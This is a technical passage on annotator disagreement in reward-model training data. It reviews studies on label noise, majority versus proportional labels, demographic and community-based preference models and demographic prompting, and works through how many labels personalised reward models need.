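In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested how a reward model handles such requests when its training data mostly have one annotator per item. For 150 pairs of answers, three people estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. The reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with these estimates for requests with a single correct answer, and 0.57 for requests with several.

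To improve this, the researchers had a language model judge each training pair ten times, as a substitute for ten annotators. They turned the results into a margin m and changed the training penalty:

$$m=\frac{|k-5|}{5}\qquad\qquad -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-m\big)$$

Here k is the number of judgements, out of ten, that favour the first answer. If all ten agree, m is 1, and the reward model has to put the scores further apart to get the same penalty than if they split six to four, which makes m only 0.2. The correlation rose to 0.63 for requests with several correct answers and stayed at 0.80 for requests with one. With only 150 pairs, the gain could be due to chance. Both the estimates and the ten judgements were also guesses about what people would prefer, so real users might divide differently.

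### Telling error from judgement

Each source of disagreement should respond differently to three simple tests.

| Source | Ask the same person again | Clarify and measure again | Ask for a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Answer often changes | Little effect | Reason is missing or doesn't fit the answers |
| Unclear instructions | Answer may change | Agreement rises | People describe different tasks |
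| Ambiguous request | Answer may change | Agreement rises | People describe different readings |
| Taste | Answer mostly stays the same | Little effect | Reasons concern style |
| Conflicting values | Answer mostly stays the same | Little effect | Reasons appeal to different principles |

Asking the same person again gives a baseline for inconsistency. Suppose annotators slip on 10% of labels at random. Someone who labels a pair twice will give the same label 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. Two people who truly prefer the same answer will also agree 82% of the time, and two who truly differ will agree 18% of the time. If different annotators agree on 60% of pairs, the share d on which they truly differ satisfies

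$$0.82\,(1-d)+0.18\,d=0.60$$

which gives a d of about 34%. Without the repeat labels, a developer couldn't separate this from the slips.

Researchers who have repeated labels in this way found a lot of inconsistency. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), people judged ambiguous pictures again after five months. Their scores correlated at 0.79 with their own earlier scores, compared with 0.67 between different people. People agreed with themselves more than with others, but a good part of the disagreement would also appear if one person judged the same pictures twice.

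In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts for subjectivity. Their first scores had been almost unrelated to each other, but their new scores had a correlation of 0.68. The annotators' new scores correlated less with their own earlier scores, at 0.58 and 0.42. Stable differences of opinion can't explain much of the first disagreement, because they would have appeared the second time too.

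Disagreement also depends on how the question is asked. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 computer science students label 720 pairs of answers in two formats, one where they rated each answer from 1 to 5 and one where they chose the better answer. The kappa between a student's own preferences in the two formats was 0.50, not much above the 0.38 and 0.40 between different students within each format. Only about a quarter of the items with large disagreements in one format also had them in the other. Much of the disagreement on an item may therefore come from the format the developer chose.

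The repeat test has limits. An annotator who always prefers longer answers without reading them will be consistent and still wrong, and one who remembers an earlier choice may simply repeat it. People can also change their minds for good reasons.

Clearer instructions can raise agreement a lot. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 annotators. One group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. Another applied detailed written criteria for hate speech. The third received only a short definition. Fleiss' kappa, a measure related to Cohen's kappa but for more than two annotators, was 0.20 for personal opinion, 0.78 with the detailed criteria and 0.15 with the short definition.

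This doesn't show that the low agreement came from confusion, because the detailed criteria told annotators which view to apply. They could agree on the label and still disagree about what was hateful. To test for confusion, a developer can clarify the question without giving the answer, for example by telling everyone to use their own judgement and ignore company policy. Any disagreement that remains is more likely to come from differences in taste or values.

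Annotators' reasons can reveal mistakes that the other tests miss. If an annotator rejects an answer because it "gives no source", and the answer does give one, the developer can ask for another look. A Community Alignment annotator preferred one answer "for its measured advice and recognizing each child develops at their own pace". Another parent might want firmer advice, and neither would be wrong. Reasons take more effort to collect than clicks, though, and people can invent one afterwards for a careless choice.

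### What happens to a six-to-four split

Suppose ten annotators have read two answers properly, and six prefer A while four prefer B. If the developer takes a majority vote, the item is recorded as "A" and looks the same as one on which all ten chose A. The developer could instead record 60% for A and 40% for B. The training penalty is then 60% of the penalty for a label favouring A plus 40% of the penalty for a label favouring B.

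| A's lead over B in reward score | Predicted share preferring A | Penalty with the majority label | Penalty with the proportional label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.41 | 60% | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 1.62 |

With the majority label, the penalty keeps falling as A's lead grows, so training pushes the reward model towards certainty. With the proportional label, the penalty is lowest at a lead of 0.41, where the reward model correctly predicts that 60% prefer A. The proportional label therefore preserves the disagreement in the reward model, but later training with a weak KL penalty can still remove it.

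Collecting more labels for each item makes a majority vote more likely to pick the more popular answer. Across many items on which 60% of the population prefer A, a vote among 11 randomly chosen annotators will favour A on about 75% of items, and a vote among 101 on about 98%. This helps with factual questions, because if each annotator independently has a 60% chance of being right, a vote among 101 is right about 98% of the time. On contested questions, it makes a 60% majority look nearly unanimous.

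Proportional labels would be the wrong choice for the factual question, because they would train the reward model to treat a mistake that 40% of annotators make as a view that deserves 40% of the weight. Even on a contested question, these labels include careless mistakes along with opinions, so developers still need to check for them first.

Removing disputed items avoids having to choose. When Dsouza and Kovatchev dropped the pairs with the largest disagreements, about 13% of the total, the weighted kappa for students' comparisons rose from 0.43 to 0.72. They describe the remaining data as high quality. But removing disagreements always raises agreement, whether or not the remaining labels are more accurate. A model trained on that data would also have fewer examples of the questions people disagree on most.

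### The two purposes of labelling

Röttger and colleagues argue that developers should choose between prescriptive and descriptive labelling before collecting labels. Prescriptive labelling asks annotators to apply one stated rule, such as a social media company's policy on hate speech. Descriptive labelling records what different people believe. If the developer doesn't choose, some annotators will follow what they take to be the rule and others will give their own opinion. The resulting labels won't reliably show what people think or consistently follow any one standard.

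In prescriptive labelling, a good label follows the rule. If two annotators disagree, at least one has misapplied the rule, or the rule doesn't cover the case. Developers can correct the annotator or rewrite the rule. High agreement is therefore a sign of quality, though not proof, since annotators may all misread the rule in the same way. Google's advice to use experts whose kappa is above about .8 makes sense because those experts had a policy to apply.

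The rule may still be a bad one. Röttger and colleagues warn that whoever writes it can ignore minority views, and that it will leave gaps for personal judgement. But outsiders can read a written rule and object to it, which they can't do when a majority vote has hidden the choice in the labels.

In descriptive labelling, a good label is an honest report of what the annotator thinks after reading the material properly. A supporter and an opponent of the death penalty can give opposite labels that are both good. The level of agreement therefore doesn't show whether the labels are good. Annotators may agree because the item is easy, because they come from the same background, or because every available answer takes the same side, and they may disagree because some of them were careless. Developers have to check other things, such as whether annotators were paying attention, whether they would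 give the same label again, and whether they resemble the population whose views the dataset is meant to record.

Coyne draws a similar distinction by asking why annotators' choices should count. If annotators stand in for the developer, or provide evidence about a fact, agreement between them is a reasonable check. If they are a sample of public opinion, or have some authority to decide on the public's behalf, neither agreement nor a gold label written by the developer is a reasonable check. Rejecting annotators who disagree with the developer would then defeat the purpose of asking them. For a sample of public opinion, Coyne recommends preserving the proportions of differing views. Where annotators have authority to decide, a majority vote may be fair, as it can be in an election, but that requires a moral argument as well as statistics.

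Coyne recommends dividing the annotators' work into separate questions and choosing the right method for each. For an answer about the death penalty, a developer could have someone check the statistics against a reference source and correct any mistakes. Trained annotators could apply a written rule about whether the answer gives both sides, and the developer could check their work by measuring how often they agree. A sample of the public could say whether they approve of the answer, and the developer would record every response, including those of the minority.

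## Does belonging to a group predict what a person prefers?

A model trained on one group's labels gives every member of that group the same answer. It can suit them better than a pooled model only if they agree with one another more than they agree with outsiders.

### Variation between groups and within them

Suppose eight people rate how offensive a comment is, from 1 to 5. Four younger people give it 2, 3, 3 and 4, and four older people give it 3, 4, 4 and 5. The younger group's average is 3, the older group's is 4, and the average for everyone is 3.5. Statisticians measure the spread of such ratings by their variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, and they can split it into two parts:

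$$\sigma^2=\underbrace{\sum_g p_g(\mu_g-\mu)^2}_{\text{between groups}}+\underbrace{\sum_g p_g\,\sigma_g^2}_{\text{within groups}}$$

Here p_g is group g's share of the people, μ_g is its average rating, μ is everyone's average, and σ_g² is the variance among the group's own members. In the example, each group's average is 0.5 from the overall average, so the variance between groups is 0.5² = 0.25. The variance within each group is 0.5. The total is 0.75, and age accounts for a third of it. Predicting the age group's average for each person would leave two thirds of the squared error from predicting the overall average, 3.5, for everyone.

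The same split applies to a choice between answers A and B. The next table assumes two groups of equal size, with A and B equally popular overall.

| Share preferring A in each group | Variation between groups | Correct guesses if the group is known |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 4% | 60% |
| 70% and 30% | 16% | 70% |
| 90% and 10% | 64% | 90% |

Even when two groups clearly differ, knowing which one a person belongs to may only slightly improve a guess about their preference. If two groups of equal size split 60–40 and 40–60 between two options, a guess based on the person's group would be right 60% of the time, compared with 50% without knowing the group.

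Variation within a group comes partly from stable differences between its members, which a personalised reward model could learn, and partly from careless or inconsistent labels, which no model can predict.

### Five datasets with annotators' backgrounds

*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model can learn to predict a person's labels from their age, gender, race and education. It combined five existing datasets, with 147,297 labels from 2,614 American annotators. Annotators answered "yes", "unsure" or "no" in the safety task and used five-point scales in the others.

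| Task | Material | Texts | Annotators | Labels per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimacy | Tweets | 1,993 | 261 | 48 |
| Offensiveness | Reddit comments | 1,500 | 262 | 50 |
| Politeness | Emails | 3,718 | 506 | 50 |
| Safety | Conversations with a chatbot | 350 | 104 | 350 |
| Sentiment | Tweets | 14,071 | 1,481 | 41 |

The researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to predict how a particular annotator labeled a particular text. Some versions of the model received only the text. Others also received the annotator's four attributes, an arbitrary number that identified the annotator, or both. They trained each version 30 times and tested it on new texts labeled by annotators it had learned from and on annotators it had never seen.

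| Added to the text | New texts, familiar annotators | New annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Four attributes | Small gain on all five tasks | Negligible gain |
| Identity number | Much larger gain | Negligible gain |
| Both | About the same as the number alone | Negligible gain |

The measure was macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to how well a model identifies each rating. Scores on all five tasks were between roughly 0.2 and 0.5, so even the best models often got individual ratings wrong. On the offensiveness task, one rating was so common that the model trained on text alone almost always predicted it, and that model scored slightly below a Llama model with no training on the task.

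An identity number can't help with a new annotator, because the model has learned nothing about that number. Attributes such as gender should help if they are related to how people rate. If women in the training data rate emails as more polite than men do, new women annotators should tend to do the same. Attributes did help with annotators who were in the training data, so Orlikowski and colleagues looked for what the model had learned from those attributes.

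The researchers compared annotators who had a unique combination of attributes with those who shared a common one. In the intimacy data, 16 annotators were white women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, but only one was a Pacific Islander man aged 45 to 49 with a high school education or less. Those four attributes identify him, so a model could use them to memorise how he rates. Adding attributes improved predictions most for people with unique profiles and brought no consistent gain for those with common ones. If the model had been learning real group patterns, predictions should have improved for the common profiles, where it had the most people to learn from. The researchers therefore concluded that the model had used rare combinations to identify individuals.

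They also considered another explanation, that people with rare profiles have had experiences that affect their ratings more strongly. The data can't rule this out, because nobody can test a profile on a new person if only one person has it. But the large gain from identity numbers makes the first explanation more likely.

The result is strong evidence that these four attributes add little in datasets of this size, but weaker evidence that background never matters. For the test on new annotators, the model learned from only 182 people in the intimacy task and 183 in the offensiveness task, with few from any minority. Orlikowski and colleagues also cite an earlier study with the opposite result, in which demographics improved predictions and annotator ID numbers made them worse. Others have found that background matters most when the text concerns the annotator's own group, as when gay annotators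 judge homophobic comments.

The gain from identity numbers seems to conflict with Eldagla and colleagues' finding that personal weights barely improved predictions of real people's choices. A likely reason is that ratings reflect how people use the scale. A model given the identity number of someone who calls most comments "very offensive" can easily predict their ratings. When that person compares two answers, the habit raises both scores and cancels out. Identity may therefore be less useful for predicting the comparisons that developers usually collect.

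### Models trained on different groups' ratings

Some studies have found clear differences between groups. *Your Mileage May Vary* (Wang, Cercas Curry and Plaza-del-Arco, 2025) found that demographic groups differed significantly in which answers to dilemmas they preferred, and that features of the wording, such as tentative phrasing, predicted some of those differences.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, went further and trained models on different groups' ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to gender-related requests on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. The researchers used a model without safety training to generate the answers so that some would be objectionable.

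A regression estimated that men had 18% lower odds than women of giving the answers a higher toxicity rating. Black participants had 44% higher odds than white participants of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and conservatives' odds were more than a quarter higher than liberals'. These differences are smaller than they sound. If half of white participants rated an answer above a certain point, odds 44% higher would put 59% of Black participants above it.

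Members of the same group also disagreed with one another. Their agreement on toxicity, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (which is read like kappa), was between 0.33 and 0.44 in every group the researchers compared. The groups' average ratings differed, but group membership predicted individual ratings poorly.

The researchers then used direct preference optimisation to fine-tune seven models of 1 billion to 14 billion parameters on equal numbers of ratings from each group. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' responses. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 4.6 points higher than those trained on Black participants'. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 3.5 points.

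This is evidence that a group's ratings can change a model's behaviour, though all seven models were trained on ratings from the same sample of participants, and another sample might give different results. It doesn't show that group models serve their groups better, because GPT-4o-mini scored the models for emotional awareness, and its scores may match one group's view of emotional awareness more closely than another's. The published comparison also doesn't test whether Black participants preferred the model trained on Black participants' ratings.

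How the researchers prepared the ratings had a larger effect than whose ratings they used. The table shows how fine-tuning changed the original models' toxicity.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| All ratings, reduced to three points | −0.225 |
| All ratings, reduced to two points, without neutral ones | −0.198 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
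| Majority rating for each answer | −0.158 |
| First rating for each answer | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than majority voting did. Some of the differences between methods probably come from the amount of data. Raters disagreed on 85% of the answers, so keeping only those with full agreement left little to train on. But averaging did nearly as well as keeping every rating, even though, like majority voting, it leaves one rating per answer. A majority vote records ratings of 1, 1 and 5 as 1, while the average preserves some of the third person's objection.

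### Online communities

People choose online communities partly because of how they like questions answered, whereas demographic groups are broad and nobody joins one for that reason. In *COMPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) collected about 1.4 million comparisons from 187 subreddits, which are separate forums on Reddit. The subreddits covered five topics, and those on the same topic often had different values or rules. For example, two history forums may get the same questions, but only one demands detailed answers with sources.

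The labels came from votes by a forum's users. A comment counted as preferred if it had at least twice as many upvotes as an earlier comment on the same post. The earlier comment had been visible for longer, so timing was unlikely to explain its lower total.

The researchers put the subreddit's name in front of each question during both imitation training and direct preference optimisation, so that the model would adapt to the community. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, then asked GPT-4 which of two answers would get more upvotes in the named subreddit. They also trained separate reward models with and without the name.

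| Topic | Reward model accuracy, without and with the name | Model given the name beats model without it | Answer for a random subreddit beats answer for the right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 65.7%, 66.0% | 56.7% | 47.8% |
| Science | 66.1%, 66.2% | 55.6% | 44.2% |
| History | 64.1%, 65.2% | 62.3% | 43.8% |
| Politics | 63.4%, 64.2% | 59.7% | 41.2% |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3%, 64.5% | 55.0% | 46.1% |

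The last column is the best evidence that the model learned something about particular communities. If the name had only prompted the model to write a good Reddit comment, any subreddit's name would have worked equally well. The random names came from the same topic, so the test didn't depend on giving a physics forum an answer meant for investors. However, it compared the right name only with a wrong one, not with no name.

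People also judged answers for eight subreddits. They preferred the model given the subreddit's name 46.5% of the time and the model without it 37.1% of the time; the rest were ties. The gap was widest on r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%, while results for history were mixed. Most of the judges weren't regular users of the subreddit, and they were guessing what its members would like. The judges agreed modestly with each other (Fleiss' kappa of 0.36).

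The gains in reward model accuracy were small, at 0.1 to 1.2 points. One reason is that a question often indicates which subreddit it came from. Kumar and colleagues found that the subreddit's name helped less when a classifier could identify the subreddit from the question. Reddit also publishes only vote totals, so the data can't show how much a subreddit's members disagree.

### Asking a model to answer as a group member

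Demographic prompting doesn't require training a group model. A developer describes a person in the prompt, such as "a Black woman", and asks an existing model to judge a text as that person would. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments with LLMs* (2025) reported that this didn't consistently help and sometimes made models worse at matching the judgments of particular groups. Orlikowski and colleagues also tried it on Llama 3 without fine-tuning. It raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score by about three points on politeness, but made little difference or slightly lowered the score on the other tasks.

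Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, examined which groups benefit. They tested 23 models on the intimacy, offensiveness and politeness data from *Beyond Demographics*, and compared each model's probabilities for the five ratings with the spread of ratings in the group. Their measure was based on the earth mover's distance, which counts how far probability has to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other:

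$$s = 1-\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\left|P_k-Q_k\right|$$

P_k is the probability the model gives to ratings of k or lower, and Q_k is the share of the group giving those ratings. A perfect match scores 1. On one comment about abortion laws, four men gave ratings of 2, 2, 3 and 3, and four women gave 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both averages are 2.5, so a model that matched the average would seem to fit both groups equally well. But the men's and women's distributions score only 0.75 when compared with each other using this formula.

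With no profile in the prompt, the models best matched white and college-educated annotators. Adding a profile improved 10 of the 11 base models, which had only been pre-trained. It improved five of the 12 models fine-tuned to follow instructions, hurt five and left two unchanged.

Profiles had an average effect close to zero on instruction-tuned models, but the effect differed by group. They moved the models' answers closer to those of white annotators and men, and further from those of Asian annotators, women and especially Black annotators. The harm was greatest on offensiveness, where the score fell by 0.074 for Black annotators and by 0.087 for Black women. A drop of 0.074 is equivalent to moving about 30% of the model's probability one rating further from the group's real answers.

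The next table shows why. It uses a scale from 0 to 1, on which one rating point is 0.25.

| Group | Group's real average offensiveness rating, compared with everyone's | Change in instruction-tuned models' ratings when the prompt names the group |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

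Women's average offensiveness rating was almost the same as the overall average, but the models rated comments as more offensive when told to answer as a woman. They also exaggerated a real difference for Black annotators. Occhipinti and colleagues attribute both errors to stereotypes, and suggest instruction tuning as a source because the base models didn't show the same pattern.

If a profile brings a model's ratings closer to a group's, that doesn't prove the model has captured the group's view. The models rated emails as much less polite than people did, and most profiles raised the models' ratings. This brought them closer to almost everyone's ratings, but only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the rating in the direction the group actually differed.

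The table also helps explain Orlikowski and colleagues' result. Its largest real difference, 0.052, is about a fifth of a rating point. If the averages of two groups of equal size differed by that much, and individual ratings had a standard deviation of one point, group membership would account for only 1% of the variance in ratings. A model could then learn very little from people's attributes.

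### Predicting a group and predicting its members

A model can be accurate about a group without being accurate about its members. If 60% of a group prefer answer A, a model that predicts 60% is exactly right about the group. But guessing from this that each member prefers A will be wrong for 40% of them. Individual differences largely cancel out in a group's total, but an assistant that talks to one person has to account for them.

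Studies that look contradictory often measured different things. Orlikowski and colleagues predicted individuals' answers, and they note that results for whole groups may differ. Ali and colleagues compared averages, and Kumar and colleagues used a community's total votes. Opinion surveys are useful training data for group predictions because they record how a group's answers divide. SubPOP (2025) is a survey dataset made for fine-tuning language models to predict the distribution of answers in a subpopulation. Occhipinti and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that a model can make such predictions from a group's name alone.

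A developer choosing an answer for one user should test how well group membership predicts that user's preferences, using people whose labels weren't in the training data. In *Beyond Demographics*, testing only on annotators from the training data would have made demographic attributes look useful.

### Chosen groups and stated attitudes

The communities people choose and the attitudes they state may predict their preferences better than demographics do, because they are more directly related to those preferences. For example, knowing that someone joined a campaign to abolish the death penalty tells you much more about their view of it than knowing that they are 50. Orlikowski and colleagues cite research on labelling sexist text in which attitudes related to the task mattered more than demographics.

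The evidence for this is still limited, and no study described here compares demographics, communities and attitudes in the same people. In Ali and colleagues' experiment, dividing participants by politics changed the models' emotional awareness by about as much as dividing them by race. Politics might have mattered more if the requests had been about taxes or immigration instead of gender.

A developer can ask users for their views, but this has risks. Kumar and colleagues warn that a record of someone's communities can expose private beliefs, that models fitted to a community may reinforce its stereotypes, and that members who disagree with their own community may feel excluded. A group model still pools the labels of people within the group, so a conservative who opposes the death penalty could get the majority's answer from a model trained on conservatives' labels, just as they could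 from one trained on everyone's.

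## How many labels a divided population needs

A group model needs labels from the group's own members, and even a large dataset may have few of them. Developers usually describe a dataset by its total number of labels, which combines three quantities:

- the number of items, such as pairs of answers
- the number of annotators who label each item
- the number of different people who supply the labels.

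These three datasets all have 10,000 labels:

| Items | Annotators per item | People | Labels per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 40 | 250 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 400 | 25 |
| 500 | 20 | 400 | 25 |

The top two cover the most subjects, but they can't show whether people disagree about any particular item. The top one also depends on the opinions of just 40 people.

### The number of people

If a developer draws N people at random, and a share p of the population holds some view, the share in the sample will fall within this margin of p about 95% of the time:

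$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

If a minority makes up 30% of the population, the margin of error on its estimated share is about 14 percentage points with a sample of 40 people and about 4.5 points with 400. A sample of 40 could give an estimate anywhere from 16% to 44%. Smaller groups may be missing altogether. A random sample of 40 has a 13% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 5% of the population.

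Collecting more items from the same people hardly helps. Suppose 30% of people choose answers of type B 90% of the time, and the other 70% choose them 10% of the time. The average for the whole population is 34%. If N people give L labels each, the variance of the estimated average is

$$\frac{V_{\text{between}}}{N}+\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{N L}$$

V_between is the variance between people's own rates of choosing B, here 0.134. V_within is the variance of each person's choices around their own rate, here 0.09. With 250 labels from each of 40 people, the margin of error is 11.4 points. Collecting 1,000 labels from each person quadruples the cost and leaves the margin at 11.4 points. Spreading the original 10,000 labels over 400 people reduces the margin to 3.6 points.

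These margins assume a random sample. If only 10% of the people on a recruitment site hold a view that 30% of the public holds, hiring 4,000 people from the site will produce a precise estimate close to 10%, about 20 points too low. InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors were not a random sample of its users, so even the 14-point margin would understate the likely error.

Calculations that ignore who gave which label can underestimate how many raters a test needs. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that, on one measure, the best number of raters per item rose when researchers accounted for how raters behave from one item to the next. It rose from 40 to 100 for DICES, a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety, and from 9 to 20 for a set of toxicity ratings.

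### When a group's own labels beat the pool

A developer who wants to know what one group thinks about a question can average only that group's labels, but the estimate, though right on average, is imprecise because there are fewer labels. Using everyone's labels makes the estimate more precise but wrong for the group by some gap g.

If a share p of the group prefers answer A, an estimate from n of the group's labels has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The squared error of the pooled answer is g². The group's own labels are therefore more accurate on average when

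$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}<g^2,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad n>\frac{p(1-p)}{g^2}$$

The next table gives the threshold for an evenly divided group, where p is 0.5.

| Gap between the group and the pool | Labels the group needs on that question |
|---|---|
| 2 points | More than 625 |
| 5 points | More than 100 |
| 10 points | More than 25 |
| 25 points | More than 4 |

A group with very unusual opinions can do better with a handful of its own labels than with labels pooled from the whole population. If its opinions differ only slightly from everyone else's, it should normally use the pooled labels.

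The calculation assumes that the developer has measured the pool exactly and that each of the n labels comes from a different, randomly chosen member of the group. If the pool measurement is also imprecise, the threshold falls. With 400 labels in the pool, a group with a 5-point gap would need about 80 labels of its own instead of 100. Careless labels raise the threshold. Random slips on 10% of labels would multiply it by about 1.6, according to the earlier noise formula.

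The gap between a group's answer and the pooled answer depends on the group's size as well as its opinions, because the group's own labels are part of the pool. Suppose a 30% minority and a 70% majority differ by 10 points. The pooled answer is then 7 points from the minority's and 3 points from the majority's, so a separate estimate becomes worth having at about 51 labels for the minority and about 278 for the majority.

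Developers don't know the gap in advance, and confirming that it exists takes more labels than benefiting from it. For a 5-point gap to be two standard errors wide, the group needs 400 labels. A developer can avoid an all-or-nothing choice by averaging the two estimates, giving the group's own estimate a weight of

$$w=\frac{g^2}{g^2+p(1-p)/n}$$

With a 5-point gap and 100 labels, w is one half, and the expected squared error is half that of either estimate alone. The developer still needs a rough idea of how large such gaps usually are.

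Real datasets often fall short of these thresholds. In the offensiveness data that Occhipinti and colleagues used, Black annotators' average rating was about 0.2 points above the overall average. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point, a typical comment would need about 23 ratings from Black annotators for their average to estimate that group's view better than the overall average does, but the dataset has only about nine ratings per comment from all annotators.

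### Sharing components between people

Those thresholds apply to each question separately, and no developer can collect 100 labels from every group on every question users might ask. A reward built from shared components reduces the number of labels needed, because everyone's labels help define the components, and each group or person needs only enough labels to estimate a few weights.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, analysed how much this saves. Their reward model takes d numerical features of an answer from an existing model and reduces them to K components. Suppose d is 4,096, K is 8 and there are 1,000 people. Fitting a separate reward to each person's labels means estimating 1,000 × 4,096 numbers, or about 4.1 million. Sharing the components means estimating 4,096 × 8 numbers for the components and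 1,000 × 8 for people's weights on them, or about 41,000 in total.

They then set an upper limit on each person's loss, meaning how much less reward that person gets than from the best possible model. When each component is a weighted sum of the features, and leaving out constants, logarithms and a small adjustable term, the limit is

$$\text{loss}\;\lesssim\; C\sqrt{\frac{K^2 d}{N L}+\frac{K^2}{L}}$$

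N is again the number of people and L the number of labels from each. C is larger when the labelled comparisons are unlike the answers the model will give. The term with N comes from learning the components, and it shrinks as more people contribute. The other term comes from learning one person's weights, and it shrinks only when that person gives more labels.

Park and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, no method can get the loss below a constant times √(K/L). A new user who gives very few labels will therefore get an unreliable personal reward, even if millions of other people helped define the components. Halving this minimum takes four times as many labels from the same person.

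The upper limit also requires people's weights to vary enough to cover every component. The labels can't reveal a component that matters only to people missing from the sample, so the sample still needs to be representative even when people share components.

For a developer who sorts people into G groups, with one reward per group, Park and colleagues use a result from earlier research. It limits how much worse a group's reward fits a typical member's labels than the best reward for that member would:

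$$\text{shortfall}\;\le\; C'\left[\sqrt{\frac{\log(2G/\delta)}{L}}+\sqrt{\frac{K G\log(L/K)}{L}}+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{disc}_i\right]$$

C′ is a constant, and δ is the chance that the limit fails to hold. The quantity disc_i measures how different person i's labels are from those of the rest of the group. It is the largest gap, across all rewards in the family, between how well a reward fits person i's labels and how well it fits the rest of the group's.

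The two square roots represent variance, the error from having too few labels. They grow with the number of groups and shrink with the number of labels. The sum represents bias, the error from treating different people as the same. It plays the same role as the gap g, and extra labels don't reduce it. Going from two groups to eight doubles the middle term, and reversing that takes roughly four times as many labels per person. Using more groups is worthwhile only if the people within each smaller group are sufficiently more alike.

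These formulas show how errors change with the number of labels, but their constants are unknown, so a developer can't use them to work out how many labels to buy.

### Accuracy and labels per person

Experiments give a better idea of the numbers. Cai, Li and colleagues developed a method called meta reward modelling for people who give few labels, and described it in *One Adapts to Any* (2026). It uses shared components and learns a set of starting weights, w₀, from which a small adjustment should suit a new person:

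$$w_u=w_0-\alpha\nabla \mathcal L(w_0;\,\text{labels from } u)$$

Here 𝓛 is the usual Bradley–Terry penalty, ∇𝓛 is the direction in which it rises fastest, and α is the step size. During training, the program adjusts the weights using 10% of a person's labels and tests the result on the other 90%. It then changes w₀ and the components so that the adjusted weights do better on that test. People whose choices remain hard to predict count for more in this update.

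Cai and colleagues tested the method on real people whose labels weren't in the training data. The table shows the percentage of choices that the reward models predicted correctly.

| Dataset | Labels from each training user | Labels from each new user | Pooled | Meta, older base model | Meta, newer base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | About 3 conversations | About 3 conversations | 64.2% | 64.9% | 65.2% |
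| Reddit summaries | 100 | 50 | 67.8% | 69.0% | 69.6% |
| Reddit summaries | 150 | 50 | 68.2% | 69.5% | 69.8% |

The older base model is probably the fairer comparison, because the researchers cite it for most of the methods they compared. Against it, personalisation gained 0.7 points on PRISM and 1.2 to 1.3 on Reddit. Collecting 50% more labels from each training user raised accuracy by at most half a point.

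Fitting each person's weights separately, without the learned starting weights, gave 63.1% on PRISM, worse than the pooled model. The pool-against-group calculation predicts this result when people differ only slightly and give few labels.

Having few labels per person also makes it hard to tell who benefits. Meta reward modelling predicted only 37.9% of choices correctly for the worst-served tenth of new users on PRISM. But with about three test conversations per person, its accuracy would fall below 50% for some people by chance, so this figure doesn't establish that the method fails those users.

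*PerSPL* directly varied the number of labels from new users. For each person, its method estimates how likely they are to choose an answer with a given score. It applies this estimate to the shared pool of unlabelled answers, keeps the high-confidence cases, and trains on them as if the person had labelled them.

In tests with simulated users, collecting 50 labels from each new user instead of 10 raised one method's accuracy by about half a point, from 65.51% to 66.03%. The accuracy of another method, meta reward modelling, stayed at about 64.7%.

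For real Reddit annotators, with 100 labels per training user and 50 per new user, the new method predicted 70.1% of new users' choices, compared with 69.8% for meta reward modelling and 64.3% for pooled training. The lead over the pooled model looks large mainly because that model did badly. It scored slightly below the 64.6% of the existing reward model it was built on, which had no further training. Cai and colleagues got 67.8% from pooled training with the same numbers of users and labels. The nearly 150,000 unlabelled answers added 0.6 points to accuracy for new users.

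The researchers also used votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' answers. With 12 labels from each new user, their method scored 81.0% and the pooled model 78.1%. There were only 19 new users, and each method's score varied by two to three points between runs, so the size of this gain is uncertain.

Accuracy may level off early because these methods estimate only two to five weights per person, which takes only a few labels. A reward with more components could benefit from more labels, but Cai and colleagues found no noticeable gain from using more than two components.

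### More items or more annotators per item

A developer with money for 1,000 labels could have one person label each of 1,000 items, or ten people label each of 100. The better choice depends on what the developer wants to learn.

If the aim is a single average, such as how often people prefer one model's answers to another's, one label per item is best. Suppose a different set of a annotators labels each item, and the budget is B labels. The variance of the average is then

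$$\frac{a\,V_{\text{items}}+V_{\text{labels}}}{B}$$

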